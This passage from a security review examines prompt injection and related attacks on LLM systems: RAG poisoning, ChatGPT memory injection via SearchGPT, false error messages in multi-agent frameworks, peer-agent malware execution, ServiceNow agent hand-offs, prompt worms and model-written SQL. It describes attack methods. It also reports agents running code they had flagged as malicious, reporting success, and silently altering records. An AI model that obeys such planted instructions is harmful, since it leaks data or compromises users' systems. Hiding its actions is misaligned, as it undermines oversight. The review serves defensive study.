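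Splitting documents weakens the attack because it can separate the text that gets a document retrieved from the text that carries the false answer. The passage that matches the question then contains no answer, so the reranker ranks it low. When the researchers split planted documents every 128 characters, the best remaining passage typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. At 512 characters, it kept about 70%. The original planted texts, at thirty words plus a question, would have fit within 512 characters without being split, so the test documents must usually have been longer. The fall to 13% may therefore exaggerate how much splitting would protect against the original attack.

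The protection failed against an attacker who knew about it. Nie and colleagues built attack documents from short, self-contained passages that each match the question and state the false answer. They tuned these against a reranker similar to the target's, with the documents cut in many different places. This attack succeeded 92% of the time on the same system. It is less certain why it works. Nie and colleagues say that tuning against the reranker contributed most, but in their results the success rate fell further without the term that keeps each passage coherent (to 43%) than without the reranker term (to 56%).

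*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar result for keyword search. It tested an attack that needs the search to return two planted documents together, using a collection of 67,941 documents from a security question-and-answer site. Vector search alone returned both documents in 38% of 50 attacks. Combining vector scores with an ordinary keyword score reduced this to zero, but it rose to between 20% and 44% once the attacker tuned the documents for both kinds of search. These figures measure only whether the search returned both documents. The simpler PoisonedRAG passages begin with the question's exact words, so a keyword search would probably rank them well without any tuning.

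Filters that look for strange text have done little. Zou and colleagues tried removing passages that a language model finds improbable, but this failed because GPT-4 had written the false articles in fluent English. A defence called TrustRAG groups similar passages together to find planted ones, then has the model resolve conflicts between sources. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%. However, the attack that Nie and colleagues built for reranked systems still succeeded 69% of the time against TrustRAG with GPT-4o. The two tests used different setups, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a defence's success against an older attack is a poor guide to how it will perform against a newer one.

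Neither of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026. Better models might detect more contradictions between sources, but that would help less when the planted passage is the only one on the subject.

### Permissions and private text

A search index can also leak documents when nobody has planted anything in it. To index a company's files, the ingestion program needs permission to read them, and the simplest arrangement is a single account that can open everything. The search then ranks passages from all of those files for anyone who asks, which makes the index a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an employee who asks about pay in her department may get an answer drawn from a salary spreadsheet she isn't allowed to open.

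Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include this among the ways a RAG system can leak private data even if the model itself is safe. They describe it as a general risk, without citing an incident. They point out that each place where data can leak needs its own protection. For example, stopping a model from memorising its training data doesn't stop a search index from serving the wrong files.

The index can store each document's access list with its passages and search only those the asker may read. If the program instead picks the top five passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have nothing left, even though the sixth and seventh would have answered the question. Copied access lists also go out of date, so an employee who loses access to a folder can keep getting answers from it until the index updates its copy.

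Access lists don't prevent a second fault, in which an outsider's text and private text enter the same context. The user is allowed to read both a stranger's email and her own contracts, so a correct permission check admits both. If the email contains an instruction, the model may follow it using what it has just read in the contracts. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, is a documented case in which an outsider's email could cause Copilot to draw on the recipient's internal data.

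Keeping strangers' text and private text in separate contexts would prevent this, but it would stop the assistant from comparing the two, as would the rule David C recommends.

### Where a planted instruction appears

Agents often find material without a vector search. A coding agent, for example, lists the files in a project and opens the ones that seem useful. The retrieval condition is then that the agent opens the file containing the planted text. To study what happens next, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, moved a planted instruction from place to place without changing its wording, and counted only the runs in which the agent had read it.

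They built one testbed for coding, one for office workflow in services such as GitHub and Slack, and one for tool use in areas such as email, banking and travel. Each had ten ordinary tasks with several parts, long enough for the agent to consult many sources. Together, the testbeds had 36 places to plant text and 24 injection tasks, which ranged from copying a password file to transferring money. Scripts checked whether the agent had carried out the planted task, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement.

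In the coding testbed, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the planted instruction 2.6 times as often when the instruction was in a documentation file (the project's README or TODO list) as when it was in a code or data file. The researchers call this pattern the "trust region effect", meaning that agents behave as if some parts of their surroundings deserve more trust than others.

Nearly all of the average difference between the README and code files came from two of the seven coding injection tasks. One was to list every file in the project and save the list for later collection, which the agent did in 86% of runs when the instruction was in the README and 19% when it was in a code file. The other was to add a database function open to SQL injection, which it did in 79% and 11% of runs. Instructions to delete a system file or to obey a suspicious website always failed. For one task, writing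 a function that discriminates between scholarship applicants, the instruction worked better in code files than in the README (10% versus 0%). Planted text seems to have worked better in documentation mainly when the request could pass for routine project work.

Part of the advantage may also come from the user's request. The prompt for every coding task included instructions to look around the project first and read any setup notes or documentation. This gives the agent some reason to treat the README's contents as guidance. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a general tendency to trust documentation.

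In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of the instructions it read on web pages and in reviews, but only 19% to 36% of those in emails. Instructions at the end of a document succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 40% for those at the start, possibly because the end was closer to the point where the model chose its next action. In the coding testbed, position made almost no difference.

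The researchers checked whether the order of reading could explain the results. They ran one workflow task 1,440 times, with its four sources in every possible order. The success rate was between 3.5% and 6.8% whether the agent read the planted text first, second, third or last. The rate varied somewhat more by source, from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack, but these rates are so low that most of the differences could be due to chance.

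When attacks failed, the models usually ignored the attacker's instructions rather than explicitly rejecting them. Of the instructions that GPT-4o read in the tool-use testbed without achieving the attacker's goal, it ignored 81.3%, explicitly rejected 0.7%, and tried but failed to follow the remaining 18%. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% and rejected 33.2%. Monitoring an agent for attacks by counting its refusals would therefore miss most failed attempts. A failed attack is also weak evidence that the agent recognised it as an attack.

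The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of file. This table gives Guo and colleagues' figures for the percentage of planted instructions that succeeded after the agent had read them, averaged over all places.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
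| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |

For the first three models, hardly any effect of placement is left to measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most susceptible model in coding, yet it opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. An attacker who chose the README because it had worked on GPT-5.4 would usually have failed with Gemini, because the agent wouldn't have opened the file.

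The low figures in the table come from one fixed wording, and a better wording can raise them considerably. The researchers trained a small model to write planted instructions and choose where to put them, using only GPT-4o as the target, and then tested the results on GPT-5.4 in 30 new tool-use cases. The trained model's text succeeded in a third of the cases, while three standard wordings failed in all of them, even when put in the same places. All of the texts reached the agent, so the difference came from the wording. One example printed in the paper was disguised as another message from the user.

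Better placement helped the attack even when the wording stayed the same. Moving a standard instruction from a random place to the one with the best record raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 39% to 77% on new tasks, but only from 26% to 35% on new kinds of attack. An attacker could get much of this benefit by simply ranking places by their past results. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-5.4's first choice of place succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the ranking's.

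Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only behaviour and didn't measure anything inside the models that corresponds to trust. Thirty tasks also can't represent all the places where working agents find text. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored instructions in data files, but the ranking of places differs between models and could change with the next release, so a developer would be unwise to exempt data files from checking.

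## One model's output as another model's input

A developer who expects strangers' text to contain instructions can have a separate model read it, one with nothing private in its context. ChatGPT's web browsing appears to have worked this way in 2025. In November of that year, Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including a way around this separation. (Tenable sells security software.)

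### A browsing model without memories

Tenable's researchers inferred ChatGPT's design from experiments, so their description may not match the actual design in every detail. ChatGPT could save facts about a user, called memories, and the product added them to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. To open a web page, ChatGPT passed the address to a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT and had no access to the memories or the conversation. When the researchers saved a memory asking for emojis in every response, SearchGPT's answers did not follow it.

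SearchGPT readily followed instructions planted in web pages. That alone gave an attacker little access to private data, because SearchGPT had none to reveal. The researchers used it to pass instructions to ChatGPT instead:

1. An attacker posts a comment containing instructions under a blog article.
2. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise the article, and ChatGPT hands the address to SearchGPT.
3. SearchGPT reads the comment along with the article and obeys it, ending its summary with further instructions meant for ChatGPT.
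4. The summary appears in the chat as ChatGPT's reply and becomes part of the conversation history.
5. The user sends another message. ChatGPT reads the history, finds the instructions in what looks like its own earlier reply, and follows them.

ChatGPT did have the user's private information, and in the demonstration it sent some of it to the attacker's server through image links that exploited a flaw in OpenAI's link check. Instructions at the end of a summary might have made the user suspicious, so the researchers hid them with a display bug. ChatGPT's website did not show text after the first word on the opening line of a code block, so the user saw an ordinary summary while ChatGPT also received the hidden instructions.

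The separation kept private data away from SearchGPT, which read strangers' text, but SearchGPT could still pass strangers' instructions into the context of ChatGPT, which held that data. The conversation history also attributed SearchGPT's words to ChatGPT. Tenable says ChatGPT followed the instructions because it didn't identify them as another model's output. This is plausible, but Tenable's post doesn't describe a comparison with a version that labelled the text as coming from a web page, and a model can still follow instructions in labelled text.

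A stricter design, the dual-model pattern, keeps the reading model's output out of the privileged model's context. That would have blocked this attack, but ChatGPT would then have had to send any follow-up question about the article back to SearchGPT instead of answering it from its own conversation history.

An attack can also reach users through ChatGPT's own search, without their choosing a page with a hostile comment. Tenable also built websites on obscure subjects, planted instructions in them, and asked ChatGPT about those subjects. ChatGPT found the planted text through search, and the text changed its answer. The site showed the instructions only when it recognised SearchGPT as the visitor and showed everyone else ordinary content, because a page containing only the instructions would probably not have been indexed.

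The technique, which Tenable calls Conversation Injection, lasts only as long as the conversation. The researchers extended it by getting SearchGPT to include in its answer an instruction for ChatGPT to save a memory. In their demonstration, ChatGPT saved a memory that the user wanted every response to include a private detail in a form that would leak it. Memories go into the system prompt, so text that began as a stranger's blog comment ended up next to OpenAI's own instructions. It affected every later conversation, and deleting the comment would not have removed it.

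It is unclear how much of this OpenAI has fixed. Tenable says it reported all the issues and worked with OpenAI to fix some, but doesn't say which. Its separate advisory on the memory attack, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, says the vulnerability "remains unpatched". But the advisory's timeline ends in March 2025, after six requests for an update with no recorded reply, so it may predate the fixes. The researchers did most of their work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. They show the comment attack working on GPT-5 and the memory attack on GPT-4o. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* also reports that OpenAI patched some of the flaws and that others still worked. Tenable demonstrated the attacks but didn't publish success rates, so its report doesn't show how reliable they were.

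### Status messages and false errors

ChatGPT and SearchGPT form a simple pair, in which one model sends queries and the other returns answers. Larger systems divide a task among several agents, for example one each to read files, browse the web, write code and run it. An orchestrator typically chooses which agent acts next. The agents help it track progress by sending data, such as the contents of a file, and status messages, such as "finished" or "permission denied". Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call the status messages metadata and describe an attack that exploits them.

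Suppose a user asks such a system to show her the contents of a file that arrived by email. The orchestrator sends the request to the file agent, which opens the file. The attacker has written the file to look like an error message saying that the reader lacks permission to view the contents and must run the file as a program to get access, followed by the attacker's code. The file agent passes the text back, and the orchestrator mistakes it for a real error message and tells the code agent to run the file. The attacker's code then takes control of the computer.

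The file agent read the file successfully, and the "error" was the file's contents. But data and status messages both reached the orchestrator as text from the file agent, and the orchestrator could not reliably tell them apart. In ordinary software, a program that opens a file usually gets either the contents or an error code from the operating system through separate channels, so nothing written inside the file can produce a real error code.

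A more cautious orchestrator might refuse to act on errors, but such systems are useful largely because they respond to them. If a web page has moved or a file is in an unexpected format, the user wants the system to try something else, and the attack relies on this same behaviour.

Triedman and colleagues define the attack by its effect on the sequence of actions. They represent the system as a directed graph, in which the agents *A*₁, …, *Aₙ* are the points and the connections between them are the arrows. Writing *Aᵢ*(α) for action α by agent *Aᵢ*, and adding *d* when the action involves an outside document, a run of the system might look like this:

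*A*₁(α) → *A*₂(β) → … → *Aₙ*(σ, *d*) → *Aₙ*(τ)

They call this list an action trace. Each arrow is a control-flow decision, in which the system uses the output of one action to choose the next. The attacker replaces *d* with a document *d′* so that the trace becomes:

*A*₁(α) → … → *Aₙ*(σ, *d′*) → attack trace

Under this definition, the system runs normally until it reads the document, and everything after that is what the attacker specified. The attack trace can be exact code or a goal described in ordinary language. In the file example, the trace is that the orchestrator orders the code agent to run the file and the code agent does so. The definition still applies if every agent follows its own rules and does its job, like the compiler in Hardy's story of the confused deputy, while the sequence as a whole serves the attacker.

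The researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building such systems. For AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a written record of progress, Selector uses an orchestrator that keeps no such record, and Round-Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. They tested with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI.

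In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a malicious web page. For AutoGen and MetaGPT, the page led the system to download and view a file containing the false error. For Crew AI, the page directed the system to download and run the harmful program. The program was a reverse shell, which connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker control the victim's machine. The researchers ran 60 trials for each combination of framework, orchestrator and model, with ten for each pairing of three error messages with two versions of the user's request. They modified the code agent to record the attack instead of carrying it out.

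They compared the results with two baselines. One used three known wordings for indirect prompt injection, and in the other the user asked directly for the malicious action. The table gives the share of trials in which the system would have run the attacker's code, averaged across models.

| System | Malicious web page | Known injection wordings | Direct request by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
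| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With Round-Robin and GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded every time, but with MetaGPT and Gemini 1.5 Flash it succeeded in 2% of trials. The averages are also approximate, since plain means of the paper's figures for each model range from 48.5% to 76.5%, instead of 45% to 64%.

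The results for GPT-4o are the best evidence that a system can be less secure than the model it runs on. When a user directly asked for the malicious action, systems running on GPT-4o never carried it out and refused outright 72% of the time, but the malicious web page succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials with the same model. The Gemini models are less informative because they never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40% of the time. They account for 61 of the 67 successful direct requests and for MetaGPT's high figure in the last column.

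The attack also worked on Round-Robin, which has no orchestrator to mislead and gives the code agent a turn whatever the other agents report. It presumably worked because each agent sees part of the history of what the others have done, so the false error still reached the code agent. Removing the orchestrator would therefore not remove the vulnerability.

The attack's success also depended on how the text arrived. When one page held both the false error and the code, the attack succeeded only 19% to 22% of the time on AutoGen. A screenshot of the page used in the main test, with no readable text behind it, succeeded 27% to 36% of the time. Malicious files already on the user's computer succeeded 58% to 77% of the time on AutoGen and Crew AI but only 3% on MetaGPT. A longer attack on Crew AI, in which the system had to compile a profile of the user from stored personal data and send it out,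 succeeded 3% to 65% of the time, depending on the models and on whether the text came from a file or a web page.

In some runs, one agent noticed the danger, but its warning had no effect on what the next component did. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in its comments, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file agent then wrote one itself, with a comment saying not to execute it, and the code executor executed it. In another run, no one had directed the system to an attack file. After describing a harmless file, the system explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

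Triedman and colleagues argue that this attack differs from indirect prompt injection because it targets the messages that coordinate the system and succeeds where injection fails. The distinction about targets is useful, but the claim about success is weaker. The false error message contains an instruction to run the file, so by the usual definition it is an indirect prompt injection with a good pretext. The baseline shows only that three older wordings failed, which mostly lacked such a pretext, and not that prompt injection in general fails against these systems. OpenAI's observation that the best injections now resemble social engineering fits the results just as well.

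*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates similar attacks, in which a web page or other outside text redirects a multi-agent system. The rates in Triedman and colleagues' paper are probably out of date, since its four models date from 2024. Several 2026 models almost never obeyed the fixed wording that Guo and colleagues tested, but a false error message might work better, because it gives the agent a reason to comply that fits the task.

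### Commands from a peer agent

A model might also obey another agent more readily than a person or a document. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) claim to have found this in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They gave agents access to a terminal, which let them run any command the user could, and tried to get them to install malware. The current version covers 18 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

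The malicious command reached the agent in three ways. In the direct condition, it came in the user's message. In the retrieval condition, the researchers hid it in a document in tiny white text on a white background, and the agent retrieved the document in response to an innocent question. In the peer condition, a first agent with no terminal retrieved the same kind of document and passed the command to a second agent that had one. The researchers recorded whether the second agent ran the command.

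All 18 models ran the malware in the peer condition, compared with 17 in the direct condition and 15 in the retrieval condition. An earlier version of the paper, which tested 17 models, reported much lower figures. The last column below comes from adding up the current version's results for each model and prompt.

| Source of the command | Earlier version: share of models vulnerable | Current version: share of models vulnerable | Current version: share of model–prompt pairs that succeeded |
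|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 41.2% | 94.4% | 74% |
| A retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 58% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% | 81% |

The peer condition ranks first in both versions, but the order of the other two is reversed. The list of models and the test also changed slightly. In the earlier direct condition, the researchers gave the agent the text of an infected document and asked it to run any commands only if they seemed safe, which encouraged it to refuse. In the current version, they tried six prompts in each condition, with up to three runs of each. A model counts as vulnerable if it runs the malware even once, so "100%" means that every model failed at least once in up to 18 attempts, not that a peer's command always works.

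The peer effect looks smaller when counted by prompts instead of models. The user's prompts succeeded in 80 of 108 model–prompt pairs, and the peer's in 88. Most of the increase came from four models that were relatively hard to attack directly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 ran the malware for one of the six direct prompts and four of the six peer prompts, and Llama 4 went from none to four. Five other models ran the malware slightly less often for the peer than for the user. The difference in success rate between the peer and a retrieved document is larger and appears in more models.

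Lupinacci and colleagues say that only trust between agents can explain the difference, because they kept the agents' internal structure the same. Two other things also changed, so the experiment does not support this claim.

The first difference is the text around the command. The user's prompts and the retrieved documents surrounded the command with one of two crude attempts at persuasion. One demanded immediate execution, in text with digits in place of some letters, and the other told the model to ignore what it knew and refuse to answer until it had run the command. A model might well take such language as a sign of an attack. In the peer condition, the first agent passed on only the command, so the second agent never saw that language. The researchers take this to show that peers need no manipulation, but there was no trial in which the user sent the bare command, so it is unclear whether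 the sender or the wording made the difference.

The agents' instructions also differed. According to the system prompt in the peer condition, other agents would call on the model to complete specific operations. The prompt in the direct condition described a technical assistant whose user requests might contain text, explanations or commands. Both prompts included an instruction to complete tasks "efficiently and securely". An agent whose only stated purpose is to carry out operations for others has a fairly good reason to follow the instructions it receives, even without any special trust in machines.

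Models may simply be doing what they are told, which would explain most of the results. Lupinacci and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the direct condition, some models recognised the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

A smaller experiment points the same way. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, and tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker could still try to add a second command after the address. All three models passed it to the tool when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from a peer, because the second agent took only the address it needed. If models simply trusted peers more, the peer condition should have been the easiest to exploit here too. But all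 three models carried out the peer's attack when the tool instead wrapped a program whose own options allow it to run other commands.

A fair test would hold the command, the surrounding text and the receiving agent's instructions fixed, and change only the sender's name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) comes closer by studying the identity that an orchestrator sees next to each agent's response. The orchestrator acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another agent had contradicted it. Hiding the identities was the defence that helped most consistently, which suggests that the label itself affects which agent the orchestrator trusts. This is better evidence for misplaced trust than the malware experiment, although it doesn't test whether a model trusts agents more than people.

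Confirming the identities made the problem worse, because it made the risky label more credible. Authentication between agents would help against an outsider pretending to be one of them, but the file agent in the false-error attack was genuine. Verifying who sent a message does not show whether a stranger shaped its contents, just as the genuine signature in Zheng and Yang's payment example did not show whose account number it covered.

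The cause matters to developers mainly because it affects the remedy. If models defer to peers, developers could train them to be more suspicious of each other or hide from them who sent a message. If models carry out whatever instructions they can, giving the receiving agent a narrower tool is more dependable. The `ping` results suggest that this can help without any change to the model, as long as the tool really is narrow.

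### A support ticket that reached a second agent

The experiments above used test systems that researchers built. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security tools for business software, reported similar behaviour in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist, running with its default settings for connecting agents. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal support requests. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, found that Now Assist agents could discover one another and share out work even when no one had placed them in the same workflow.

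This requires that the underlying model supports the discovery of other agents, that the agents belong to the same team, and that each is marked as discoverable. All three conditions hold by default. The platform automatically puts agents into one team when a customer publishes them to the same chat channel, often without the customer realising, according to AppOmni. When an agent can't finish a task alone, an orchestrator looks for a suitable team member.

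Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. One ticket, called the restricted ticket here, had confidential contents.

The ordinary user submitted a new ticket. In its description field, she instructed any agent reading it to copy the restricted ticket's description into the new ticket before doing anything else, and to find another agent if it couldn't. Later, the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent read the instructions, and the system brought in the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text into the new ticket. The ordinary user could then read it by opening her own ticket.

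AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores the text in the system and waits for someone with more access to have an agent read it. By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator, so the agent had access to the restricted ticket even though the person who wrote the instructions did not. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role, and to send records out by email where the customer had enabled it.

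ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. In comments reported by The Hacker News, Costello agreed that the behaviour was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI, and said this was what alarmed him.

ServiceNow's position has some merit. The administrator was allowed to perform every operation, so the access rules worked as written. Customers want agents that pass work to each other, and they can prevent the attack themselves. According to AppOmni, it succeeds only if the agents' tools run without anyone approving each action, and customers can require approval for tools that change records or send email. They can also put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets has no access to one that edits records.

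AppOmni replies that customers can't be expected to change settings they don't know about. It has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells AgentGuard, which monitors agents for such behaviour. But most of its advice concerns settings that customers can change without buying anything. Calling the behaviour intended doesn't answer the objection that an ordinary user can use an administrator's agent to read a ticket she has no right to see.

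The dispute is about who should bear the burden of a safer setting. If agents were undiscoverable until an administrator connected them, new customers would have some extra work and lose some convenience. With discovery on by default, the customers most at risk are those who never read the revised documentation. Safer defaults seem better, at least for agents that can edit records, because the person harmed may not be the one who chose the settings.

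David C's rule would also have stopped the copying, because neither the agent reading the ordinary user's ticket nor any agent it called could have opened the restricted ticket. Separate teams approximate this rule more loosely. They leave the first agent vulnerable to the planted instruction but limit what it can get other agents to do.

AppOmni's post describes a demonstration in accounts Costello controlled, and neither the post nor The Hacker News reports that anyone used the technique against a customer.

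### Prompts that copy themselves

In the ServiceNow case, the planted text only had to affect two agents in turn. An attacker can also write text that tells a model to repeat it in its output, so that the next agent to read that output copies it again. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari found that such prompts could spread through a multi-agent system and cause harmful actions more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o, according to Triedman and colleagues' review. The same review describes Morris II, an email worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi that spread between assistants in a simulated company, though its success depended heavily on how each assistant retrieved old messages. *AgentWorm* (2026) criticises such experiments as too artificial and reports a self-copying attack that passed through several agents in OpenClaw, an ecosystem of long-running agents with broad access to their host computers. *Autonomous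 LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crosses between different agent frameworks without any human action. It stores itself in files that agents later load into their contexts, and whether a file can carry it depends on where the file's contents appear in the context. The paper also finds that, contrary to a common assumption in security, reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one, because the text takes effect when a model reads it. These are researchers' demonstrations, and they don't show how fast a worm would spread among agents that different people run with different settings. Standard tests would help little for now. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to the next.

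## Databases, browsers and shells that run model output

Many of the attacks described so far worked only if a model followed planted text, and newer models often ignored it. A database, by contrast, runs any valid query that the account sending it has permission to run. A shell, the program that carries out typed commands, runs the command it receives. If a developer connects a model's output directly to either one, only the model's behaviour determines what runs.

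In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examine the sinks of a typical web application one at a time. Like Singh and colleagues, they conclude that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw instead of creating a new one.

| Sink | What the model supplies | What the receiver does | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | A query | Runs it with the application's permissions | Other people's records, or the power to change and delete them |
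| HTML renderer | Text containing markup | Builds a page from it and runs any script inside | Control of the victim's session on that site |
| Shell or code evaluator | A command, program or expression | Runs it | Whatever the application's account can do on that machine |
| Server-side URL fetcher | A web address | Requests it from inside the company's network | Access to services that outsiders can't reach |
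| Object deserialiser | Structured data describing an object | Rebuilds the object in memory | Stored secrets, and sometimes the ability to run code |

### A question that becomes a query

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a small job site with a chatbot that answered questions from the site's database, which had one table of users and one of job postings. They used LangChain, an open-source framework that connects models to other software. A user could ask the chatbot, for example, for the five highest-paying jobs in London.

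1. LangChain builds a prompt that contains general instructions, a description of the tables and Alice's question. The prompt ends with a form to complete, which has fields for the SQL query, its result and the final answer.
2. The model fills in the query field. LangChain stops it there, because otherwise it would go on to invent a result.
3. LangChain extracts the query and runs it on the database.
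4. LangChain adds the rows that come back to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model writes an answer in English.

The query in step 3 is unremarkable:

```
SELECT jp.title, jp.salary, jp.location
FROM job_postings jp
WHERE jp.location = 'London'
ORDER BY jp.salary DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

Alice has no account on the database, but the chatbot has one that can read every table and run every kind of statement. The database applies that account's permissions to any query the model writes from Alice's questions. If she asks for everything in the users table, the model writes the query and LangChain runs it. The chatbot is then a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

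With LangChain's standard prompt and GPT-3.5, that request, a plain-English request to change another user's phone number, and a command to delete a whole table each succeeded in all 30 attempts. None of them needed trickery, because nobody had told the model to refuse.

### Why query templates don't fit

The usual cure for SQL injection, which OWASP also recommends for model output, is the parameterised query. For Alice's question, it would look like this:

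```
SELECT title, salary FROM job_postings
WHERE location = $1
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5;
```

This works because the programmer wrote the structure and the user supplies only the value, such as "London", for the gap marked `$1`. In Pedro and colleagues' chatbot, the model writes both, because the developer added it to handle questions that need differently structured queries. Alice, for example, might have asked for the average salary in each city, or for jobs that pay more than the London average.

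A program could still take the model's finished query and move its values into parameters, but this would add little protection. A request for everyone's email address might become `SELECT email FROM users`, which contains no values to move. A request for user 2's address contains one value, the number 2, which is valid. In classic SQL injection, text entered as data becomes part of the command. Here, the database receives a well-formed query from an account with permission to run it, but the person asking has no right to see the rows.

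Query templates suit a chatbot with a narrower job. If the site's users ask only twenty kinds of question, the model can choose from twenty prepared queries and fill in the values. The program should take the user's identity from her login, not from the model, because an attacker could otherwise get the model to fill in someone else's. Users can't ask questions that the prepared queries don't cover.

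### Rules in the prompt and rules in the database

Pedro and colleagues first tried to protect the chatbot by adding rules to its prompt. One rule was that the model must never change the database and must write "REFUSE" if asked to. This rule stopped a blunt request to ignore the rules and delete a table, but it failed when the attacker's message included a made-up record of the chatbot carrying out the same request, followed by the request again. The model continued the pattern in all 30 attempts.

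Another rule stated the current user's ID and required the model to return only that user's data. This worked at first. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for rows in which the user ID was both 2 and 1, which returned nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2 now, the model treated the attacker as user 2, again in every attempt.

An attacker can also reach the chatbot through the database itself, because step 4 puts stored rows into the prompt. Anyone can write a job description on this site. The researchers planted one that began like the answer field of LangChain's form and claimed there were no postings. When another user asked about the jobs, the chatbot repeated the false claim every time. LangChain's SQL agent, a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question, repeated it in 60% of attempts.

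The SQL agent allowed a worse attack. The planted description contained text that imitated the end of the agent's work on the user's question, followed by instructions to change a named user's email address and return to the original question. The agent ran the update and answered the question normally, without mentioning the malicious posting. An attacker who can change the email address on an account can often take over the account.

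These results come from 2023 models. The researchers tried seven and judged five reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the five. It needed more elaborate prompts, and it was the only one on which the email attack failed completely. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the address changed, but the model mentioned this in its answer or kept repeating the update. Newer models would presumably refuse more of these requests. However, the wording alone doesn't show whether a request for the users table is an attack, because a site administrator might ask for the same thing.

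The more dependable defences in the paper act on the query after the model has written it. If the developer gives the chatbot a database account that can only read, the database itself rejects every update and deletion. That leaves the problem of who may read what. For this, Pedro and colleagues wrote a program that replaces each mention of a protected table with a smaller query that selects only the rows the user may see. For user 5, the query `SELECT email FROM users` becomes:

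```
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

Rewriting the query this way is probably the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for model-written SQL. The model still writes the query, but ordinary code determines which rows it applies to. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. It works only if the program recognises every mention of the table, however unusual the query. PostgreSQL, the database the researchers used, can also enforce such conditions itself through row-level security, so their statement that database permissions apply only to whole tables is too pessimistic.

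Neither measure stops the false claim that there are no jobs, because the attacker doesn't need a forbidden query. Only a second model that checked query results for planted instructions caught it, and this added about 0.4 seconds to each check. The researchers call this a partial defence, since an attacker could try to mislead the second model too. They also tried loading a user's own data into the prompt in advance, so that the chatbot had less need to query the users table. Together, the four defences blocked all seven attacks on a bookshop application, but nobody had redesigned the attacks to get past them.

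### Code the application wants

A similar problem arises when a developer runs code that a model writes. Early language models were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain included a "maths chain" that asked the model to translate a question into Python and then ran the result. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes this design in general terms and gives an example in which an attacker words a maths question so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or send back its contents.

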